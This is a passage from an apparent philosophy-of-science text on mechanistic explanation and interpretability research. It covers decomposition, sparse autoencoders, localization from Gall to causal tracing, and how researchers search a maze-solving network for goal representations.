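Bechtel and Richardson raised the difficulty themselves in the ninth chapter of *Discovering Complexity*, "'Emergent' Phenomena in Interconnected Networks", which deals with networks of simple connected units, the predecessors of today's neural networks. Zednik explains why Bechtel and Richardson considered non-decomposable systems beyond mechanistic explanation. Scientists often use the strength of interactions to tell where one part ends and the next begins, so if everything interacts about equally, no boundary stands out. They can still divide the system arbitrarily,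 but then it is extremely hard to say what each piece contributes.

Povich and Craver take a milder view of the same kind of system, saying that a regular network of simple nodes is still a mechanism because it has organized parts that interact. But they say it may have no intermediate level between the nodes and the whole. A search for a goal could then fail, since a goal would be one of the intermediate parts. An explanation in terms of single neurons could be complete without mentioning anything that scores outcomes.

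Zednik replies that Bechtel and Richardson confused how strongly a system's parts interact, which is a fact about the system, with whether scientists can discover its mechanism, which also depends on their tools. His main example is a simulated agent built by Randall Beer, which has a small artificial brain and moves sideways beneath falling objects. An evolutionary algorithm selected agents that caught circles and avoided diamonds. The successful agents scanned each object by moving from side to side before settling under it or away from it.

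The units in the agent's brain interact densely with each other, and the brain interacts densely with the environment, so the system is not decomposable in Simon's sense. Beer nevertheless divided it into two parts, the brain in its body and the agent's changing position relative to the object. For each position, he computed the sideways velocity the agent would eventually reach if its input stayed fixed. He used these velocities to explain when the agent overshoots and when it turns back, and changing the network's parameters altered its choices in ways he could predict.

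Beer's analysis does show that a system whose parts interact strongly can still be explained. But it treats the whole brain as one part. A similar analysis of the warehouse robot might predict every turn it makes without showing whether anything in the network scores outcomes. Zednik's reply is therefore a better defense of mechanistic explanation than of the search for internal goals.

Bechtel has answered the critics differently, with what he and Adele Abrahamsen call dynamic mechanistic explanation. They illustrated it in 2010 with circadian rhythms, the daily cycles of living things. In fruit flies, a gene produces a protein that builds up and suppresses the gene. The protein then declines, and the cycle starts again. Biologists found the gene and the protein by ordinary decomposition. But people cannot work out whether such a loop keeps cycling or settles down by imagining the steps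 one after another, because the outcome depends on the rates involved. They need a mathematical model, whose variables still stand for parts that experiments have identified. On this view, the mathematics describes how the parts work together, whereas Silberstein and Chemero treat it as an alternative to decomposition.

In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston thinks the critics have refuted only one version of decomposition, which he calls atomism. On this view, each part has a fixed function that researchers can specify with little reference to the rest of the system, and they should explain the whole in terms of these functions. His counterexample is MT, an area of the visual cortex. Neuroscientists long described MT as processing motion, but 94% of its cells respond selectively to both motion and depth, and electrically stimulating the area can change an animal's judgments of depth. Splitting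 MT into a motion part and a depth part would not help, because the same cells respond to both.

Burnston's alternative is contextualism. He argues that a system is decomposable as long as researchers can say what a part does in a given context, and different parts change their functions in different ways from one context to another. The drawback is that a description of a part is never finished, since a new context may reveal a new function.

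This limitation matters a lot when researchers want to know about goals, because they often care most about contexts they haven't tested. A division that works on ordinary CoinRun levels might not hold once someone moves the coin. Contextualism lets researchers decompose more systems, but they must recheck that the parts still do the same things whenever the conditions change.

Biochemists isolate parts of a pathway, study them separately and use the results to explain the whole. In *Decomposing complexity*, a doctoral thesis on biochemical pathways, White (2016) argues that this strategy requires the causal laws governing each part to stay the same when the part is back in the pathway, and that near-decomposability is the wrong requirement. He thinks these laws may often change.

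Single neurons in a neural network easily pass White's test. Each does the same arithmetic in every context, so its local law never changes. The test is informative only for larger candidates, such as a group of neurons thought to compute the direction of the charger. If the group computes something else when the robot carries a parcel, a researcher cannot rely on results from studying it on unloaded runs.

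### Choosing among divisions

Even when a system clearly has parts, there are many ways to divide it. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have not said which way is right. Her example is a nerve cell that releases signalling molecules at one end when others reach the opposite end. The textbook explanation describes membranes and channels that open to let charged particles through. Franklin-Hall's rival explanation cuts the cell into four chunks along its length. The arriving molecules change the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases molecules.

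Nobody would accept this story as a good explanation, even though every step in it is true and causal and it connects the cell's inputs to its outputs. Franklin-Hall finds that quarter-neurons meet the standards Craver has proposed for real parts. Several independent instruments can detect their properties, experimenters can change one quarter-neuron by manipulating another, and quarter-neurons exist in healthy cells as well as in laboratory preparations.

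Craver also requires that a part have a stable cluster of properties. Franklin-Hall considers this the most promising standard, but quarter-neurons have some stable properties too. Requiring the most stable parts would force biologists to explain everything in terms of basic physics. She also tries a compromise, which requires a part's relevant properties to last through all the conditions in which the cell's behaviour occurs, but quarter-neurons, suitably described, meet that standard as well.

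Her criticism is a convincing objection to a general theory of explanation, but a weaker objection to a method of discovery. Unlike dividing a neuron into quarters, dividing it into channels lets a biologist predict what a drug that blocks sodium channels will do. Researchers can choose between divisions of a neural network in the same way, according to which one predicts the effects of the interventions they care about. The right division therefore depends partly on their purpose, and one that is good for making a network smaller may be useless for finding its goals.

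Arbitrary parts like Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons are easy to produce in neural networks. Someone could divide a 32-layer network into four blocks of eight layers and label them "perceives", "interprets", "decides" and "acts". The diagram would be true in the same way as Franklin-Hall's story, since each block does receive a state from the one before and pass a new one on. But the labels would make it look far more informative than it is.

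### Networks as mechanisms

If a mechanism consists of parts that act on each other, a neural network may be too abstract to be one, whichever parts are chosen. A network is a mathematical function. Most computers that run one carry out large numerical operations on ordinary chips and contain no physical object corresponding to any of its neurons.

Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, a chapter on explainable artificial intelligence, accepts that a description of a network is not a complete mechanistic explanation, which would have to include the relevant physical details. One of his two replies is that the description is a mechanism sketch, an account that omits some structural details but still limits what the physical system can be like. Any chip that runs the network must have enough distinguishable states, and those states must change in the way the network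 specifies.

His other reply is that computing systems are functional mechanisms whose purpose is to compute. Even a Turing machine, a purely theoretical computer, has a tape and a processing device whose organized activities explain what it computes. A network's parts can explain its behaviour in the same way, whatever hardware it runs on.

The reply about sketches is the more useful of the two. When a researcher changes an activation, the chip physically changes and the robot drives differently, so there is a real causal process for the sketch to describe. The reply about purposes needs care because it relies on a purpose that computing systems have in general. A pocket calculator also has the purpose of computing, but that doesn't mean it contains a representation of an outcome it is steering toward.

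### Neurons, attention heads and features

The most obvious parts of a neural network are the ones that engineers designed, the smallest of which are neurons. Language models also have attention heads, which copy information from one position in a text to another, so that the network can, for example, connect a pronoun with an earlier name. These parts have clear boundaries, and researchers can remove or alter any one of them. But engineers chose the boundaries before training, and the functions that the network learned may not match them.

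In some cases, neurons have turned out to be good parts to decompose a network into. Rabiza describes a 2021 study in which Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI examined how InceptionV1, an image classification network, detects curves. They sorted the neurons of its first five convolutional layers into families, traced the connections between them, and concluded that the network builds curves out of lines and lines out of simpler patterns. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this account, and the resulting curve detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did. This is strong evidence for the decomposition, because the copy would probably have failed if they had missed or misunderstood a part.

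Researchers have found single neurons harder to work with in language models, because many respond to several unrelated things. If one neuron in the robot's network were active both when the battery was low and when a forklift was near, switching it off would disturb two processes at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think that the variables that matter are generally features rather than neurons or weights, and that researchers have to posit these features and then look for them, much as physicists posited subatomic particles.

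### How a sparse autoencoder divides activations

The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and, at the same time, learns to express each set of activations as a sum of a few of them.

If *x* is the list of activations in one layer, the autoencoder first computes a longer list *f*, with one number for each pattern in the dictionary. It does this by multiplying *x* by a set of weights, adding constants and replacing any negative result with zero. It then multiplies each number in *f* by the corresponding pattern and adds everything up to get a reconstruction, *x̂*. In the basic version, training minimizes

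|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … ),

where the first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalizes using many patterns or using them strongly, and λ is a number that researchers choose to set the balance between the two.

A layer with two neurons illustrates the penalty. Suppose the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0) for "lamp ahead", (0, 1) for "battery low" and (0.6, 0.8) for "forklift near". The activations (0.6, 0.8) could then mean a forklift, which gives a total of 1 in the second term, or 0.6 of a lamp plus 0.8 of a low battery, which gives 1.4. Both readings reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training favours the forklift because its penalty is lower. Two neurons can therefore carry three features, provided that the features rarely occur together. If the lamp is ahead while the battery is low, the autoencoder may wrongly report a forklift.

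Rabiza describes the 2023 study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic that made the method prominent. They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation samples from a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, and obtained more than 4,000 features. Some responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language or Hebrew text. A human rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which were which, and activating a feature had predictable effects on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues could also choose how many features to extract, and extracting more gave finer distinctions.

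Researchers have since applied the method to much larger models. But because they can choose the number of features, it was already unclear whether any dictionary size is the right one.

### Whether the division is unique

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders yield a complete list of features that do not break down further. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, and some of them improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They then trained a second autoencoder on the patterns that the first had learned, to find out whether features break down. A feature for Einstein split into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

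This happens because of the penalty. If three features often occur together, a larger dictionary can reduce the second term by giving the combination its own pattern. So whether the Einstein feature is one part or three depends on the size of the dictionary, and no experiment on the dictionary alone can show which version the model uses.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the model, training data and dictionary size the same and changed only the autoencoder's random initialization. They report that dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. The overlap varied with the type of autoencoder, and older designs were more consistent. They conclude that such a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but should not count as a list of the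 features the model truly uses.

Networks may still have natural parts despite these results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure, and such an explanation could exist even if a tool often misses it. But the results mean that finding a feature once is weak evidence that it is a part of the network. A feature that turns up again from different random starts and in dictionaries of different sizes is a better candidate. This roughly meets Craver's demand for detection by several independent devices, although the dictionaries are so similar that they could share the same bias.

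*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by Sharkey and colleagues (2025), describes a further difficulty with sparse autoencoders, which divide up activations but not the operations that turn one set of activations into the next. In Machamer, Darden and Craver's terms, a list of features supplies entities but leaves the activities unexplained.

Parameter decomposition tries to divide the weights instead. In one version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) write each table of weights as a sum of many simple components. They train the components so that the sum matches the original weights but any one input needs only a few of them. To check that the rest are unnecessary, they remove a random amount of each during training and require the output to stay almost the same. In the robot's network, one component might be needed whenever the robot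 turns toward the charger but not when it lifts a parcel.

This comes closer to what a mechanist would call a working part, because a component of the weights acts on the activations that reach it. Bushnaq and colleagues also tested the method on toy networks whose correct division they already knew, a check that nobody can run on a large language model. But the networks they divided were small. The requirement that each input use few components is also an assumption about how networks are organized, as the autoencoder's penalty is, and a network that used most of its weights for every decision would violate that assumption.

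### The sub-tasks of pursuing a goal

Since the available parts depend so heavily on the tool, researchers who want to find a goal also need a functional decomposition to tell them what the parts should be doing. "Pursues a goal" is a complex activity, and two of its sub-tasks, scoring outcomes and steering toward them, come straight from the definition of a goal. A fuller list for the warehouse robot might look like this:

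| Sub-task | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the situation | Camera image and battery reading | An estimate of where the robot is and how much charge it has |
| Representing outcomes | The estimated situation | States that could come about, such as being at the charger |
| Scoring outcomes | Represented outcomes | A value for each, which may depend on the battery level |
| Linking movements to outcomes | A possible movement and the situation | The outcome to expect from that movement |
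| Choosing a movement | Scores and expected outcomes | A command to the wheels |
| Keeping on course | The current target and new camera images | The same target until the robot reaches it or something overrides it |

Few networks would need every row. A robot that had learned a value for each location could turn toward higher values without predicting the outcome of any movement, and it could stay on course because the values don't change as it drives. The robot with only learned responses would register its situation and choose a movement, but it would have no parts corresponding to the rows about outcomes. Theories of what pursuing a goal involves differ in how these sub-tasks are arranged and which of them are essential.

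The rows about outcomes matter most for telling a goal from a set of responses, and they are also the easiest to fill in by mistake. As with the probe for the coin's position, activations that vary with the charger's position may reflect only what the camera sees. To count as scoring outcomes, activations should also change when the outcome's value changes but the scene does not, for example when the battery runs down while the robot stands still. Even then, they might only track the battery level, unless changing them also changes where the robot goes.

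The list also helps a researcher choose a dictionary. Suppose "being at the charger" is one feature in a large dictionary and three in a small one. She can check whether the single feature, or the three as a group, has the inputs and outputs the table requires. The difference in the number of features gives her no reason to conclude that the robot has one goal according to the large dictionary and three according to the small one.

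## Localization of functions in parts

After listing the warehouse robot's sub-tasks and the parts of its network, a researcher still has to match the two. A localization is a proposed match between a function and a part. Ylikoski calls it a hypothetical identification because the researcher supposes that a part carries out an operation before she has shown that it does. Examples include the claim that "these twelve units score how badly the robot needs to recharge" and Lavoisier's claim that respiration happens in the lungs.

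Bechtel and Richardson organize much of *Discovering Complexity* by how complicated localization proposals become. In a direct localization, researchers assign a whole capacity to one part. In a complex localization, they divide the capacity into sub-tasks and assign these to several parts. In an integrated mechanism, the parts also feed back on one another, so researchers can't explain the outcome by going through the sub-tasks once in order.

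### Gall and his opponents

Franz Joseph Gall, a physician working around 1800, proposed the most notorious direct localizations. According to W. W. Norton's *Franz Joseph Gall*, he thought that people with good verbal memories, like some of his rivals at school, had protruding eyes because a large organ of verbal memory lay behind them. He later identified 27 faculties, including destructiveness and physical love, and assigned each to its own brain region.

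Gall falsely assumed that a stronger faculty has a larger organ and that the skull follows the brain closely enough for a bump to reveal one. He also relied mostly on people with a striking talent or deficit and looked for a matching bump or hollow, which made it easy to find confirmation.

Pierre Flourens opposed Gall with experiments. Bechtel, in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, recounts that Flourens damaged pigeons' brains and found that the brain stem, cerebellum and cerebrum had different functions. He found no specialised regions within the cerebrum, and the more of it he removed, the worse the birds did at everything.

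Gall complained that Flourens "mutilates all the organs at once", and W. W. Norton's *Pierre Flourens and the Discrediting of Phrenology* considers Gall's complaint at least partly right. Flourens cut the cerebrum away in deeper and deeper slices. Even a shallow slice probably damaged many regions, so he would have seen a general decline whether or not those regions had specialised functions.

Later researchers returned to localization by studying brain damage instead of the shape of skulls. In 1861 Paul Broca linked the loss of speech to damage in one region of the left frontal lobe. In 1874 Carl Wernicke identified a second region where damage disturbed language in a different way, and he proposed that language depends on several areas with different roles.

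As Ylikoski puts it, a successful direct localization identifies what produces an effect but not how. Researchers still face the original problem, but in a smaller system. If Gall had been right about verbal memory, for example, anatomists would have known which tissue is responsible for remembering words, but not how tissue can make memory possible at all.

### From one enzyme to a pathway

Yeast ferments sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide, and experiments in the nineteenth century suggested that only living cells could do this. *Mental Mechanisms* (Bechtel, 2005) describes how Eduard Buchner found in 1897 that a yeast extract with no whole cells still fermented sugar. Buchner concluded that a single enzyme, which he named zymase, turns glucose into alcohol in one reaction. His finding was progress because chemists could now study fermentation outside the cell, but his explanation did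 little more than name the unknown cause.

Chemists then looked for steps between sugar and alcohol. They had already broken glucose down into three simpler compounds, including methylglyoxal, and they asked whether each compound fermented as fast as sugar. Bechtel thinks this question shows that they were held back by describing the possible steps in the same terms as the whole process. Earlier chemists had made the opposite mistake of trying to explain fermentation by counting atoms of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen.

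Both groups lacked a suitable level of description until organic chemists learned to describe molecules as carbon backbones with groups of atoms attached. Biochemists could then describe a step in fermentation as the addition of a phosphate group or the removal of a carboxyl group, and look for the enzyme that catalyzed each step.

In the 1930s biochemists discovered that the steps of fermentation were also linked in cycles, forming an integrated mechanism. Early reactions use up a phosphate-carrying compound that later reactions renew, so the early ones cannot continue for long without the later ones. In *Building interlevel pathways*, Bechtel (1986) argues that this organization is part of the explanation, along with the chemistry of each reaction.

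Bechtel argues more generally that the operations of parts usually differ in kind from the behaviour of the whole, as no single step in fermentation is itself fermentation. A researcher who searches the robot's network for the part that has the goal of recharging may be asking the same kind of question as the one about methylglyoxal. She would do better to look for a part that compares two estimates or attaches a value to a place. If she goes down to the level of single multiplications, she makes the same mistake as the chemists who counted atoms.

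After physiologists had located respiration in the cell, biochemists proposed rival direct localizations within the cell. Otto Warburg held that an enzyme containing iron drives respiration by making oxygen reactive. His evidence was that cyanide, which binds to the iron, stops respiration. Heinrich Wieland held that the essential enzymes remove hydrogen from food molecules, and that oxygen merely takes up the hydrogen afterwards. He supported this by showing that some dyes can take up the hydrogen when there is no oxygen.

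In 1925 David Keilin described the cytochromes, proteins that turned out to form a chain between the two processes. *The molecular machinery of Keilin's respiratory chain* traces how later researchers worked out this chain in detail. Warburg and Wieland had each found a real component and mistaken it for most of the mechanism. Two teams that find different parts controlling the robot's driving could be making the same mistake, and an experiment designed to decide between them would not show how the parts connect.

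### Starting with one part

If direct localizations so often turn out to be too simple, it may seem wasteful to begin with them. The main reason to do so is the size of the search. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, or 144 heads. If one head carries out a function by itself, there are 144 hypotheses about which head it is. If the function consists of three sub-functions, each of which could be in any head, there are

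144 × 144 × 144 = 2,985,984

hypotheses. At one minute per test, a researcher could check the first set in less than two and a half hours, but the second would take more than five and a half years.

She could cut the second search to 3 × 144 = 432 tests if she could check each sub-function separately, like the burglar whose dials click. To do that, she has to know what the sub-functions are, and a failed direct localization can help her find out. Suppose she removes the head that she thinks guides the robot to the charger, and the robot still sets off at the right time but drives in the wrong direction. She now has reason to treat deciding when to leave and working out where to go as separate sub-functions.

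Ylikoski argues that a failure can be more informative than a success when the hypothesis is simple, because researchers have fewer assumptions to check. A complex hypothesis can fail in so many ways that they struggle to tell which assumption was wrong.

This argument assumes that the failures differ in some useful way. If several heads do the same job and any one of them is enough, removing the model's 144 heads one at a time may show no effect every time. The researcher would learn very little from the last hundred results, and might conclude that no head has anything to do with the function. According to Ylikoski, complex localization allows for parts that are scattered or take part in several processes, but it requires that researchers can make sense of what each part does on its own. Someone who starts by removing single parts should therefore try removing groups before giving up on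 localization.

### Damage, stimulation and recording

Neuroscientists have mostly relied on damage, stimulation and recording to test localizations, and interpretability researchers have a counterpart of each.

Broca inferred what a brain region does from what patients could no longer do after damage to it. Hermann Munk used the same reasoning in 1881 when he connected basic vision with the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. In a neural network, researchers damage a part by ablation. If a behaviour disappears, the network needed that part under those conditions, but the part may have nothing to do with goals. For example, cutting a robot's power cable stops it from driving to the charger, even though the cable contains no goal. If the behaviour continues, another part may have compensated. Setting activations to zero may also put the network in a state it never enters in ordinary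 use, and later layers may malfunction because of that unusual state, regardless of what information was removed.

In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied a mild electric current to the cortex of dogs and made particular muscles contract. Steering a network by adding a pattern to its activations is a similar test. It shows that a part can produce an effect, but not that the part normally does so. If the added pattern is large enough, a researcher could probably make the robot turn left by adding it at any of many places in the network. Activation patching is somewhat more reliable because the inserted values come from a real input, although they may still be inconsistent with the activations around them.

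Hubel and Wiesel recorded from cells in the area that Munk had connected with vision, and the cells seemed only to distinguish edges. Researchers then found areas further forward in the brain that respond to motion, colour, shape and the identity of objects. Munk was right that the area matters for vision, but recording showed that it handles only an early stage. Probes give interpretability researchers similar information, but the network may not use what a probe finds, as with the coin's position.

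Because these methods go wrong in different ways, one can usefully check the results of another. Repeating a single method many times is a much weaker check, even with perfect data.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried methods from neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand at every level. They simulated the 6502, a processor from early home computers, and treated the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviours. In one experiment they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the processor could still start each game.

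Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, which covers an early version of the study, reports that removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to the three games, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all of them from loading. For some of the remaining transistors, removal stopped only one game. HackSpace's *how is your brain like a microprocessor* explains how a neurobiologist could conclude from such a result that one transistor holds the processor's "memory" of Donkey Kong.

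Transistors in a processor help with simple operations, such as adding two digits, that any program can use, so none is specific to Donkey Kong. Presumably that game failed because it needed an operation during start-up that the others didn't. The experiment correctly showed that Donkey Kong doesn't start without that transistor, but it is a mistake to describe the transistor's function in terms of the behaviour that stopped. Someone who knew that the transistor helped with addition could predict which other programs would fail without it, which is impossible from the label "Donkey Kong transistor" alone.

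Other analyses in the study did better, though none recovered the processor's overall organization. According to HackSpace, they showed that the processor's clock has two phases and that the signal for reading and writing is highly significant. The comparison with neural networks is imperfect, since engineers designed the processor and a single transistor is a very small part to test. A researcher who tested better-chosen units might get better answers. Still, Jonas and Kording could not work out how the processor was organized even though they had complete access to every part and could repeat any experiment exactly, as people who study neural networks can.

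Rathkopf (2013), in *Localization and Intrinsic Function*, calls a function task-bound when researchers ascribe it to an anatomical area and cannot describe it without mentioning a task from their experiments. The term fits "starts Donkey Kong". Rathkopf begins with the widely shared view that the brain has no area for the tennis forehand, and suggests that this is because no brain area has a behavioural task as its principal function.

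Rathkopf's main example is the hippocampus. By 1984 a specialist could list 20 theories of what it does. Researchers who had animals find a hidden platform in cloudy water concluded that the hippocampus maps space. Others, who trained animals to connect bins of food by smell, concluded that it draws inferences from one association to another. He thinks this way of defining functions made the spread of theories more or less inevitable.

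He wants neuroscientists to keep task-bound functions, because a hypothesis about a narrow range of conditions is easier to test, but he objects that these functions can't explain why a part has its structure. Bechtel argues, much as Burnston does, that the operation a brain region performs can vary substantially with its interactions with other regions.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

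Researchers often check a localization by changing the part and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested how far this check can be trusted. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and 652 facts that it could complete correctly, such as which country a city is in.

To localize a fact they used causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model. In one example, the model reads a sentence that begins by saying the Space Needle is in the city of, and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers then run it again with random noise added to the representation of "Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. On the last run they keep the noise but restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes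 back:

(*p*(restored) − *p*(noised)) / (*p*(original) − *p*(noised)).

If restoring certain layers brought the probability up to 0.47, their tracing effect would be 0.469 / 0.922, or about 0.51.

Hase and colleagues then used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights in one layer so that the model gives a false answer. ROME did not work best in layers with a large tracing effect, although it should have if causal tracing identifies the place to edit. At layer 6, where ROME's designers usually apply it, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

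These figures need some caution because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all combinations of method and task, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain. Tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, even in a task they had designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible.

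They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to. Since each layer adds to what earlier layers have computed, an edit to one layer can override information from another. They think causal tracing addresses where the model carries information, which is a different question from where to intervene, and they don't conclude that the method is wrong.

GPT-J is small by current standards, and Hase and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend to larger models, so the exact correlations are weak evidence about the systems that companies deploy today. But their point about inference doesn't depend on the model's size. If edits succeed in almost any layer, a successful edit in one layer is poor evidence that the layer held the fact. Similarly, a researcher who makes the robot avoid the charger by changing a layer near the wheels has not shown that the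 layer contained the goal of recharging.

### The maze network

Langosco and colleagues, who moved the coin in CoinRun, also trained networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of these networks to find out what represents its goals. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image. It receives a picture of the maze and chooses one of four directions or stays still.

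The network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. It received a reward when it reached the cheese, which was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes, went toward the top-right corner in others, and reached neither in a few.

Mini and colleagues first tried to predict where the network would go without examining its internals. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split at some square. The network got the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate. Using three distances, they predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The number of steps from the split to the cheese mattered, and the straight-line distance seemed to matter too. An efficient cheese-seeker would ignore straight-line distance,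 because cheese on the other side of a wall can be many steps away. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues more than one goal, depending on the maze, and that it is more attracted to cheese that looks close.

They then recorded the 32,768 activations at a layer about halfway through the network. These form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. They looked at pictures of the channels for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels with high values at the cheese's location. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 11 channels out of 128, too many to test them all. Looking at pictures made the search manageable, but it could only find channels that track the cheese in a way people can see.

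To test whether the network uses these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations in 200 mazes with activations from other mazes. The network's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. This difference is good evidence that the channels affect behaviour largely through the cheese's location. But if they affected behaviour only in that way, the 11% should have been close to zero.

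A second test gave weaker support. Mini and colleagues measured the average change in the network's move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. Substituting activations from a maze with cheese at a random location changed the probabilities by 1.26%, and substituting activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed them by 0.88%. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. They acknowledge that this is less than they expected from their hypothesis. The two tests are compatible, because an average over all squares can hide large changes at the few squares where the network has a real choice.

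In one experiment, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 unchanged. The network then often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the cheese. It was harder to redirect to places far from the path between its starting point and the top-right corner.

They measured this control by removing the cheese and calculating, for each target square, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path there. If the path has *n* steps with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the measure is

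(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

On 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. On a ten-step path with a value of 0.647, the chance of going straight to the target without a wrong or wasted move is only 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%. With 0.695, it is about 2.6%. In both cases, the network could also reach the target after a detour.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer from this that the network also has mechanisms for seeking cheese outside the 11 channels. They had found a complex localization of part of the capacity, in which several channels have overlapping functions.

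Steering with added activations has since become a common technique for language models. Researchers depend on probes and learned features in these models because they cannot look for a bright spot on an activation map. The maze network is still a useful case study because the researchers could see the target, move it, and compare the effect with that of moving its representation.

### The location of the cheese and the preference for it

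Mini and colleagues call the channels they found goal representations. The channels clearly represent where the cheese is, but this does not show that they also contain a preference for reaching it, because moving a target inside a network can redirect its behaviour without changing what it prefers. If someone alters the charger's position on the robot's internal map, the robot will drive to the wrong place, but it will still be trying to recharge.

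Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by recording the network's activations in a maze with cheese and subtracting its activations in the same maze without cheese. When they subtracted this vector from the activations during a run, the network became much less likely to head for the cheese. The intervention seems at first to have changed the network's preference for cheese.

Further results suggest that subtracting the vector instead hid the cheese from the network. In several mazes, the network with the vector subtracted behaved just as it did when there was no cheese. The vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a preference for cheese should apply wherever the cheese is. Adding the vector didn't make the network seek cheese more. This is also easier to explain if the vector represents the cheese's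 presence, because the network could already see the cheese.

Mini and colleagues made a second vector from a pair of mazes that differed in whether a path led to the extreme top right. Adding it drew the network toward that corner, and they suggest that the network tracks a priority for going there, which the vector raises. A priority would be much closer to a preference than a location is. But the mazes differ in layout, so the vector may only make the network respond as if a path to the corner were open. Subtracting the vector didn't weaken the pull of the corner, and neither explanation accounts for this result very well.

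A better test for a preference would be to look for an edit after which the 11 channels still show the cheese in the right place but the network no longer goes to it, wherever it is. A smaller edit of the same kind should shift the balance between cheese and corner. For example, a network that used to go to cheese up to fifteen steps from the split might no longer go to cheese ten steps away. These effects would be hard to explain as a change in the network's perception.

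Such an edit may not exist, because the weights after the middle layer might turn "cheese here" directly into a tendency to move that way, without any activation that stands for how much the cheese is worth. The network would still have a goal in the broad sense, since it would represent a target and steer toward it, but the preference would be in the weights. A search of only the activations would find the cheese's location but not the preference.

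"Cheese-tracking" is also a task-bound description in Rathkopf's sense. The channels may respond to any small object that stands out against the corridors, and testing the network in mazes with other objects would help to settle this. But if the preference lies elsewhere in the network, studying these channels further will not reveal it. To search elsewhere, a researcher needs some idea of how a target, its value and the choice of a move might fit together in one network.

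## Instantiation of an abstract mechanism schema

Researchers found channels in the maze network that track the cheese, but they did not find what makes the network prefer the cheese to the corner. To look for it, they need a description of how a target, its value and the choice of a move could work together. Darden calls this kind of description a mechanism schema. It describes a type of mechanism abstractly and leaves roles open for particular parts and activities. She calls filling these roles schema instantiation.

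### Filling the roles

In Darden's procedure, a researcher first chooses or constructs a schema and lists its roles, then makes the schema less abstract piece by piece as evidence comes in. Philosophers often describe instantiation as replacing the variables in a formula with values. Darden finds this too restrictive, because a scientist can work out one role in detail while another remains unspecified.

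Research on cystic fibrosis has proceeded in this piecemeal way. People with the disease inherit two faulty copies of a gene for a protein that moves chloride ions across cell membranes. Medical researchers know these early steps well, but when Darden and colleagues wrote about the disease in 2017, nobody could say exactly how faulty chloride transport damages the lungs. In their diagrams, a black box stands for an unknown component, and a grey box for one that researchers can describe only by its function. How many boxes researchers need to fill depends on their purpose. They can leave most of the later steps blank if they want to replace the faulty gene, but they have to understand a later step to design a drug that acts on it.

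Suppose a researcher finds units in the warehouse robot's network whose activation rises as the battery runs down, and finds that changing them alters when the robot leaves for the charger. These units fill the role in her schema of registering the need to recharge. If the robot sometimes finishes a delivery first, the schema also needs a component that weighs the delivery against the low battery. This component is still a grey box, so she can investigate which later units receive input from both the battery units and the units that register a parcel.

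Darden treats an unfilled role in a schema as a sign that more work is needed. But the network may have no part that fills the role, because the schema could be wrong or the network could produce the same effect without a separate part.

### Where schemas come from

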